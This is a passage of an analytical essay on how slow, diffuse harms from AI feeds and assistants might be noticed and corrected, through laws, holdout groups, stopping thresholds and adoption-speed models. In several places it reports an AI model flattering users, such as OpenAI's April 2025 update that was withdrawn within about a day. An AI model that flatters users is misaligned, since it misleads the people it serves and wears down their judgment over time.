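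Carl Shulman's objection to Christiano also applies here. People whose AI systems do what they want can use them to find and undo the damage. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that each system may do exactly what its user asks while institutions become less responsive to people. A company may be satisfied with an AI system that cuts its costs, and a voter with an assistant that summarises the news, though neither has asked for institutions to stay responsive. But Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using AI to defend people's interests, through delegates that negotiate on a person's behalf, so the disagreement is partly about whether this will happen without deliberate effort.

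The argument's main weakness is that governments still need their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. Today's slow harms from feeds and assistants arose while this need existed, so its loss cannot explain why governments have been slow to correct them. At most, the argument implies that correction will become slower if the need disappears.

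### Speed, updates and the number of suppliers

AI reaches people faster than earlier products did, although Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the headline figures mislead. A popular chart shows ChatGPT gaining 100 million users in two months, but they point out in their guide that it took about another year to reach 200 million. They also note that less than 1% of users tried its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after OpenAI released them.

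Even if AI spreads slowly, it may spread faster than institutions can correct its harms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, which looks normal compared with electricity's, half of all firms would use AI in less than five years. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, but five years is much shorter than the 14 years between the first warning about social media and the first binding limit on it.

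AI development could speed up if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would not remove the barriers to using AI, most of which lie outside the technology. But they concede in their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens, and Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) makes an exception for this case. Scott Alexander, who criticized their essay, treats self-improvement as central to the dispute. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, makes some of the same points as Alexander with newer evidence. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. For slow harms, the practical danger is that developers replace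 each model before anyone has finished studying its effects.

Continuous updating also makes correction cheaper. Refiners needed new equipment to make petrol without lead, but OpenAI withdrew a flattering model in about a day. If a central update cut the starting cost of removal in the earlier example from $1 million to $100,000, the deadline would move from 6.6 years to 13.3. Updates help with faults that a developer can edit, such as a ranking weight or a model's tone, but they do not restore a reviewer's lost skill or undo workflows that a company has rebuilt around the system.

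Frequent updates can also make a regulator's evidence outdated. The European Commission took two years to reach a preliminary finding about TikTok's design, and a platform like X can change its ranking weights several times in that period. A company can then truthfully say that evidence against last year's version doesn't apply to the current one.

Having only a few large AI suppliers can also make correction both easier and harder. A regulator can reach most users by dealing with a handful of companies, much as governments dealt with the few makers of CFCs. But when nearly everyone uses the same few systems, researchers lose their comparison groups, and a government may depend on the company it is supposed to regulate. Narayanan has become more concerned about this kind of dependence. In a July 2026 essay included in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, Narayanan and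 Akash Kapur warn that businesses risk lock-in as AI stops being an interchangeable commodity.

### Regulators that use AI, and money in AI politics

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over drafting, interpreting and enforcing the law to AI, because it is cheaper and faster than officials. Law might then become too complex for people to follow unaided, and a review of an AI system's decision might itself rely on AI. For slow harms, the problem starts earlier, when regulators are still looking for evidence of harm. A regulator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the evidence on AI assistants may miss whatever it misses, and officials who stop reading the evidence themselves may lose the skill to notice such gaps.

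AI can help regulators see harms that people would miss. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to find rare risks in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, too many for a team of inspectors to read. A regulator with the same access could look for gradual changes across millions of users. This would require companies to share the data and inspectors to check a sample of the results by hand.

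Companies can use the same tools to produce more evidence and objections than a regulator can answer. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that competition in fields such as legal services is so intense that productivity gains tend to feed an arms race instead of benefiting society. If the regulator and the company each produce ten times as many pages, the case may take just as long.

Political spending on AI regulation is already large. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had launched a network of political groups called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The network opposes what it regards as excessive AI regulation, especially rules that differ from state to state. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that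 supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

This spending supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that economic power is used to influence politics, but their theory about human labour isn't needed to explain it. Olson's account of small groups with large stakes predicts it equally well, and tobacco companies spent in the same way for decades without AI. The gift from Anthropic also shows that the industry is divided. Such a division helped with lead and ozone, when a large company came to benefit from a limit. But neither side represents users whose assistant makes them slightly worse at judging advice, since those users don't know it and have no reason to organise.

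### What current laws ask companies to track

Laws passed since 2024 are a more direct test of whether institutions are adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence, but a review in the law journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes. A law can help with a slow harm only if someone is looking for that harm, so the main question is what each law requires companies to measure.

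The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and it applies whether the distortion is the maker's aim or only the system's effect. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, state that harm can accumulate over time. But a case would have to show that the system led people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and link those decisions to actual or likely significant harm. A model that learned to flatter from thumbs-up clicks might not count as using a manipulative technique on purpose. The ban also doesn't require anyone to look for such effects.

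Other parts of the EU AI Act require developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines broadly enough to include effects on public health and on society as a whole. Developers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. An official code of practice names four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could decide that years of flattery from a model pose a systemic risk and study the effects, but the Act doesn't specify how long to follow users or what to compare them with.

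The Act's most relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Providers must collect performance data throughout a system's life and help the people overseeing it stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Few feeds or general assistants fall into this category. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the Act's strict high-risk requirements as one reason AI would spread slowly in sensitive areas, so the delay weakens that part of their case.

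Two American states have laws on companion chatbots, the product most relevant to induced preference shifts. New York's law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243 has a similar requirement for suicidal users and requires companies to remind children every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, the California law will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

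A count of crisis referrals does not measure whether users became lonelier over two years or changed their standards for friendship. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that an earlier version of the California bill would have restricted techniques that encourage excessive engagement, including rewards at unpredictable times, and required companies to report how often a chatbot was the first to bring up suicide. Lawmakers removed both provisions before passing the bill. The remaining provisions address an acute danger that a company can recognise in a single conversation.

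Laws on the most advanced models focus even more on sudden events. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system that cost 100 million people $50 each would do $5 billion of harm but fall outside this definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on incident reports.

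In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor normally checks the controls a company already has, so it will have no measurements of long-run effects on users to check unless the company decides to make them.

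| Law or agreement | What companies have to do | Must they track long-run effects on users? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Avoid banned techniques | No |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Assess risks, report serious incidents | Only if the developer identifies them as a systemic risk |
| EU high-risk duties (postponed) | Monitor performance for the system's lifetime | In part, but not for most feeds and assistants |
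| New York and California companion laws | Respond to suicidal users, give reminders | No |
| California and New York frontier laws | Publish safety plans, report incidents | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | No such commitment reported |

These laws are evidence that institutions can adapt, since California and New York acted on companion chatbots within a few years of the chatbots becoming popular. However, legislators were responding to reported suicides, and they wrote rules about suicide. The risk assessments under the Digital Services Act come closer to covering cumulative harm, but the Act lets platforms choose most of the measurements.

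### What would count as evidence within a few years

Narayanan and Kapoor expected 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 because they think it depends on political choices. Their 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests is easier to test. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against a person's interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it does make the prediction look less likely to hold. It also suggests that companies and campaigns could use AI to influence the public debate about regulating it.

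The best evidence that institutions can adapt would be a binding change to a popular feed or assistant because of a cumulative harm, without a death or scandal to prompt it. A final decision in the TikTok case that changed the established feed would come close, as would a successful case under the EU's manipulation ban that relied on harm building up over time. Either could happen by 2030. Researchers could then check whether users were better off, because a rule that companies obey only on paper would be weak evidence.

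Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of new laws and the proportion of popular content that people create. A sharp change in these measures would show that institutions need people less, but not that they serve people less well. Showing that would also require evidence that protections had weakened, and had weakened most in the occupations where AI had replaced the most work. Early signs might include governments cutting spending on training for those occupations, or ignoring complaints from workers in them that they would previously have acted on. If labour's share fell by several percentage points and governments still corrected harms as quickly as before, that would be strong evidence against the theory that institutions serve people less well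 as they need them less.

To distinguish between the two positions, it would help to examine cases in which a regulator has both good evidence of a slow harm and the power to stop it. If regulators usually act within a year or two of getting the evidence, the main obstacle is a lack of information, and better measurement will help. If they regularly fail to act, and fail most often when the people harmed contribute little in taxes or work, that would strongly support Kulveit and colleagues' claim. A lack of correction by 2030 would not distinguish between the positions, because American regulators took 51 years to limit leaded petrol even when the economy ran on human work.

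## Deployment practices that keep reversal possible

An organisation can deploy an AI system in a way that reveals signs of slow harm sooner and keeps the system easy to remove, without waiting for governments to get faster at correcting such harms. Both measures cost money, and economists have studied since the 1970s when such spending is worthwhile.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much later generations will value it. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can act on what they learn. Economists call this benefit option value (or quasi-option value), and it exists even for people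 who don't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company is considering an AI system for the next ten years. There is an 80% chance that the system will yield 10 a year and a 20% chance that a slow harm will turn this into a loss of 30 a year. The average is 2 a year, so a system that the company can never remove is worth 20. Alternatively, the company can pay 1 a year, for as long as the system runs, to keep removal possible. If it learns the truth after t years, it either keeps a good system for all ten years, gaining 90 after upkeep, or removes a harmful one after losing 31 a year for t years. On average this is worth

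0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 31 × t = 72 − 6.2t

| Years until the company learns the truth | Value of reversible adoption | Gain over irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 | 53.4 | 33.4 |
| 6 | 34.8 | 14.8 |
| 9 | 16.2 | −3.8 |
| Never | 10.0 | −10.0 |

Keeping an exit is worth the upkeep only if the company notices the harm within about 8.4 years. After that, it uses the exit too late to recover what it spent. Noticing the harm one year sooner is worth 6.2, or about six years of upkeep, but only if the company still has an exit.

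The practices below either speed up learning or keep the exit open.

| Practice | Step of the correction loop that it shortens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Noticing, and removal because fewer people depend on the system | Delayed benefits |
| Long-lived holdout group | Attribution | Some users go without |
| Stopping threshold fixed in advance | Decision | False alarms |
| Following the same users over time | Noticing | Less privacy |
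| Regular work without the AI | Noticing and removal | Slower work |
| Rehearsed operation without the AI | Removal | Lost hours |
| Retained older versions | Removal | Servers and maintenance |
| Exit plans and data portability | Removal | Planning and spare suppliers |
| Expiry dates on approvals | Decision | Repeated reviews |

### Releasing in stages and holding some users back

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a system to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. In the example, the company could start with 10% of users for three years. This rollout would be worth 52.4 on average even if the company could never take the system away from those users, provided that the truth still emerged after three years. That is almost as much as reversible adoption, and it requires no upkeep.

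Software companies already release products in stages. Apple lets app developers spread an update over seven days, starting with 1% of users, and OpenAI released four versions of its language model GPT-2, from smallest to largest, over about nine months in 2019. But OpenAI's April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users reached everyone within two days. A rollout that lasts days can catch crashes and obvious misbehaviour, but not a harm that takes two years to appear. Developers find longer stages hard to justify because they can see the benefits from the first week, while a slow harm doesn't show up in the early figures.

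A long-term holdout group, whose members don't use the system, preserves a comparison group after nearly everyone else has adopted it. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group to show that the ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. Twitter had the comparison group from the start but published this finding more than five years later.

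Google provides better evidence that long experiments can lead to a correction. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore all advertisements. They showed groups of users different amounts of advertising for a long time, then showed every group the same amount. Any remaining gap in clicks had to come from what users had learned. This method separates lasting changes in users from a product's immediate effects, which an ordinary comparison of two products can't do. Google used the results to halve the number of advertisements on mobile searches. However, Google loses money when people ignore its advertisements, so it had a strong reason to correct this harm.

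A holdout group can be small. By the earlier formula, detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes 39,200 people per group, or about one in 2,550 users of a system with 100 million. The comparison can still fail because people in the holdout group may switch to a competitor's similar product, and they live among users whose behaviour the system has changed. The company also chooses what to measure and can end the comparison whenever it likes.

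### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping threshold is a measured level, agreed before launch, at which the people in charge will withdraw a system. It speeds up the decision because, once people depend on the system, nobody has to argue about what counts as enough evidence.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American medical study, shows how a threshold can catch a slow harm. In the 1990s it began randomly assigning 16,608 women to take either combined hormone pills or a placebo. Doctors had prescribed such hormones for decades. The researchers planned to follow the women for about eight and a half years but stopped after an average of 5.2, because breast cancers among the women on hormones had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The pills caused about eight extra breast cancers a year for every 10,000 women, too few for any one doctor to notice.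 American prescriptions for hormones fell by more than a third within about a year.

A company could adopt a similar rule for an AI system that its staff supervise. For example, if reviewers who used to catch 80% of planted errors began catching fewer than 70%, they would work without the system until the rate recovered.

Thresholds also produce false alarms. A team that checks growing data ten times, accepting a 5% risk of error each time, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Trial committees therefore demand stronger evidence at early checks, which delays detection. A threshold covers only harms that somebody thought to measure, and a company can change a threshold it set itself. The medical trial avoided the problem of self-set thresholds partly by giving the data to an independent committee.

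### Following users over time

Two proposals from 2026 address changes that single answers don't reveal. One would require developers to look for these changes, and the other involves searching what users say in public for signs of them.

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer of an assistant used over months has a relationship with its users like a trustee's with a beneficiary. The developer controls the assistant's behaviour and memory, and users can't check whether the assistant serves them. They come to rely on it, and its design encourages this by presenting it as acting for them. In law, a person in the trustee's position (a fiduciary) owes the beneficiary loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

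The duty of care includes a duty to find things out. Users who read their own conversations one at a time can't see a drift that takes months, but the developer can see it in the combined data. On Lange's account, a developer that could detect such a pattern and doesn't try has failed in its duty, whether or not anyone was harmed. He proposes four measures:

- The developer monitors its users as a population, closely enough to find harms that build up.
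- It sets its alarm thresholds to catch gradual drift as well as sudden failures.
- It writes down what happens when the monitoring finds a problem, including who is responsible.
- Outsiders with no commercial tie to the developer review these decisions, including any claim that monitoring would cost too much, and can publish what they find.

Lange acknowledges that monitoring gives a developer power over the users it protects, because the developer can see things about them that they can't see themselves. A design that protects privacy can legitimately limit what the developer must know, but a developer could also choose such a design to stay ignorant. Lange would distinguish the two cases by the developer's reasons, so he wants those reasons in writing.

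Lange's argument is philosophical, and he does not test whether the measures work. Legal scholars have disputed earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, partly because a platform's business conflicts so deeply with its users' interests. Lange narrows the idea to long-term assistants and accepts that a developer must stop the conflicted activity if it can't keep its commercial interest in engagement from shaping how it trains an assistant.

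Public commentary can provide evidence of harm without a developer's cooperation. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 for descriptions of harm from AI. The model selected 575,000 posts and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Reactions to product changes showed up within days. The search also found problems that expert lists had missed, such as grief over withdrawn AI companions.

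The model's first selection of posts was rough. Two of the researchers checked 100 posts and found that 35 of the 50 it had selected were about harm from AI, as was about one of the 50 it had rejected. If those shares held for the whole set, about 170,000 selected posts would not belong and about 100,000 relevant ones would be missing, though the second estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single post. Rowe and colleagues expected the later sorting to remove some of the errors.

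A more serious limit for slow harms is that people can post only about what they notice. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. Rowe and colleagues found few posts about effects on society, and they note that individuals struggle to connect such effects to a particular system. Posts about grief rose most sharply when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o and when it finally retired the model. A developer that relied on such signals would hear promptly from people hurt by a removal, but might never hear from people the model had slowly harmed.

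### Keeping people able to work without the system

Having staff regularly do some work without AI helps an organisation stay able to stop using it. The organisation can also track their unaided results over time, and a fall can reveal a loss of skill that ordinary records don't show. If AI halves the time each case takes, doing one case in ten without it adds only 10% to the total time.

Organisations outside AI have used this practice for a long time. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions allowed. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because its students needed it to pass a Coast Guard licence exam. A licence or exam that tests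 unaided work can preserve a skill that an employer no longer thinks is needed.

There is only weak evidence that occasional practice is enough to maintain the skills of people who use AI. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI but still found fewer adenomas than before. People may need more unaided work, or longer stretches of it, as the Norwegian doctors had when their tool was taken away.

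A rehearsal tests the organisation as well as its staff. Netflix, for example, runs software that randomly switches off its own servers during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that keep running when a server fails. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to test their IT continuity plans at least once a year.

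A team can pass a short drill without AI and still be too small to handle its full workload without it. Suppose five people use AI to handle 100 cases a day, which once took ten people. In a one-hour drill, they can show that they still know how to do the work, but in a month without AI they could handle only 50 cases a day. The organisation also needs a plan for which cases would wait and whom it could hire.

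### Keeping something to go back to

OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update in about a day because it still had the previous version. Keeping an old model available requires paying for servers, security fixes and safety checks, and the cost grows as fewer people use it. Reverting also helps less the longer a system has been in use. In April 2025 the old version was only days out of date, but users who had spent two years with a flattering assistant would bring their changed expectations to its replacement.

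Going back to an older version does not help when every available product has the same fault. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that companies tend to concentrate on a few designs, so by the time a harm appears, the main design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs rather than safety or efficiency shaped the choice of reactor. He proposes public funding for alternative designs, even while one design dominates. He also suggests a library of documents and images with tamper-proof time stamps, so that people could later tell genuine records from ones made by AI.

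Customers can plan in advance how they would leave a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to document and test exit plans for technology from outside suppliers that supports critical functions, and to identify alternatives. The law doesn't single out AI, but a bank that relied on a supplier's model for such a function would need an exit plan for that model. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice. As adopted, it also bans switching charges starting in January 2027.

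Such rules help more with moving files than with moving work. A prompt that staff have tuned to one model may fail with another, which is one reason Palantir faced rebuilding parts of its software when the Pentagon dropped Claude.

Individual users also need a way to leave an AI system. Lange cites a study that found posts about mental health in the Replika user community rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update changed how the app's AI companions behaved. He proposes that developers announce important changes in advance, explain them, allow a reasonable transition and let users take their history with them where the technology permits. Rowe and colleagues recommend similar steps. These measures make removal less painful and may also reduce opposition to it.

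Lange proposes a constraint that could slow corrections. He argues that a developer acts in bad faith if it reshapes an established assistant to fit its own view of what is good for users, on grounds the users never agreed to, even if that view is right. He makes exceptions for legal requirements, preventing abuse, and protecting children and third parties. A developer that changed an assistant purely for its users' own good would have to justify the change more fully and consider letting them keep the old behaviour. But if the assistant had already changed what users wanted, the most affected users might be the most likely to keep the old behaviour. Lange suggests that outside reviewers could judge whether users can no longer see their own interests clearly.

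### Letting approvals expire

When approval for an AI system has an expiry date, the system is withdrawn unless its owner applies to keep it, so the owner has a strong incentive to collect evidence for the application. Without an expiry date, a system normally stays in use until somebody organises its removal, which the victims of a thinly spread harm rarely do.

The EU first authorises a medicine for five years. Regulators then review its benefits and risks again before renewing the authorisation, usually without a further limit. Certificates that independent bodies issue for some high-risk systems under the AI Act last at most four or five years, but few recommendation feeds or general assistants need one.

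Reviewing approvals before they expire takes staff, and regulators often run late. The EU approves pesticide ingredients for a limited time, but it extends approvals when delays in the review are not the applicant's fault, so some products have stayed on sale for years past the original expiry date. A review can also become a formality if nobody has gathered new evidence. An expiry date works best when a holdout group or a long-running user study will produce results before then.

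### Lost benefits, competitors and the ethics of withholding

Cautious deployment can also harm people. In the example, the system has an 80% chance of being good, and if it is, limiting it to 10% of users for three years forgoes benefits worth 27. The people who would have gained from it are as thinly spread and as hard to identify as the victims of a slow harm.

*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models how a health system can adopt too little AI. In the model, policymakers weigh patients' interests against the finances of healthcare providers, who earn income from human reviews. While AI is weak, providers gain from using it and push adoption beyond what is best for patients. Past a certain point, each improvement in the AI can reduce review income by more than it cuts costs. Adoption then falls short of what is best for patients, and the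 shortfall grows as the AI improves. The result is theoretical, but it shows that a requirement for human involvement can serve the people who supply it, so demands that people work without AI deserve scrutiny too.

Withholding a useful tool from some people also raises an ethical objection, particularly if they don't know about it. Doctors generally accept random assignment while experts are genuinely unsure which treatment is better. A holdout group meets that standard at launch, when nobody knows the long-run effects, but less clearly once the evidence shows large benefits. Meyer and colleagues also found in 2019 that people often objected to a random comparison of two policies even though they would have accepted either policy for everyone. A company can soften the objection by giving the holdout group an earlier version rather than nothing, but the comparison would then reveal only the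 harms that the newer version added.

A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the example, the company bears the whole loss from a harmful system, but most of the loss from a diffuse harm falls on others. Suppose the company loses only 10 a year and other people bear the remaining 20. If the truth emerges after three years, keeping adoption reversible is still worth 33.4 to society but only 5.4 to the company. The company gains from it only if the truth emerges within about five and a half years.

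*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) reaches a similar result for skills. In its model, AI assistance helps now but wears down people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems. Private users value that capacity less than society does, so they adopt more AI than is best for society. A company can profit from reversibility when it bears most of the harm itself, as Google did with its advertisements. In other cases, a rule that also binds competitors, like the limits on CFCs, removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

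### Whether slow or wide adoption reveals more

Regulators who set such a rule would have to decide how fast adoption should be. Economists disagree on this mainly because they make different assumptions about how harms become known.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a faster-growing technology that may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors could not then switch back. One example in the paper is the use of ChatGPT in secondary schools, which might be impossible to undo even after it had clearly harmed learning. The model assumes that people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, however few of them use it. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy in the model is to start with the sectors that have least to lose and add others as confidence grows.

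Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster lies ahead, an average wait of 20 years before it would strike, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one lies ahead falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because, in the model, the harm grows with the technology's power. This holds when the possible damage is large. When it is small, faster growth speeds up adoption. They say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and should be interpreted cautiously.

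In one paper's model, companies adopt AI too fast because they ignore part of the damage to others. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting the taxes would require detailed knowledge of the damage. The paper also proposes a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage may adopt AI freely and the others must wait until a set date.

Gans instead assumes that harm comes to light only through use. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible users who adopt the technology. The table applies his model to a technology that yields 10 per period if safe and loses 30 if harmful, with both periods counting equally. For laboratory work, the table assumes that researchers always find any harm by the end of the first period.

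| How a harm comes to light | Can people undo adoption? | Best adoption at first, if harm is 20% likely | Best adoption at first, if harm is 27% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 67% | 45% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

With a 27% chance of harm, the technology loses 0.8 on average in the first period. If people can undo adoption, everyone should still adopt at once, because they can stop in the second period if the technology proves harmful and keep the gains if it doesn't. If they can't undo it, the best course is partial adoption, which gives some evidence of whether the technology is harmful while limiting the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait corresponds to the last row, where laboratory work reveals the harm and adoption is permanent.

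The earlier example shows why Gans's assumption matters. A rollout to 10% of users is worth 52.4 if it reveals the truth after three years. If the smaller scale delays discovery to nine years, the rollout is worth only 9.2, less than the 20 from adopting everywhere at once and irreversibly.

Which assumption fits depends on the kind of harm. When a system harms its own users, the precision of a comparison depends on how many people are in it, not on their share of the population. Releasing a system to 1% of 100 million people already gives a million users, far more than a study of small effects needs, so wider release adds little. But a study of 1% of users can't detect harms that work through other people, such as what happens to public question-and-answer sites, or to a group's beliefs, when nearly everyone consults the same assistant. Gans mentions a social media algorithm that looks harmless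 in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once in use. Such effects may be visible only after wide adoption, and they are also among the hardest to undo.

Gans's policy advice is less hurried than his model may suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small experiments, while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause in development. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, he also finds that remedies applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. Liability would do much less about harm spread thinly across many users, because they could rarely prove their claims in court.

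Neither model covers a harm that takes both many users and many years to appear. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn from use and from the passage of time, and that the two can interact, as when a side effect becomes visible only after enough years. People then learn different things from a month with 100 million users than from five years with one million. They conclude that a regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, capping how far a technology may spread by each date and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

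They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across a wide range of cases, whatever the company privately knows and however much it ignores harm to others or overvalues its own gains. In the model, a company goes slower than the cap only when it has found a reason for caution, and this never leaves society worse off. They also prove that it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator will have no reason to abandon later. This matters for any rule meant to last for years, since a regulator may be tempted to relax a limit once many people use the product.

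Slower growth can also give people time to prepare remedies, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when harms become harder to fix at larger scale. In their model, however, the regulator can measure how far a technology has spread and knows what the benefits and harms would be worth. For a feed or an assistant, the regulator would depend mostly on the developer for evidence about long-run effects. A cap that rises only with good evidence would give the developer a reason to run long studies, but also to withhold worrying results.
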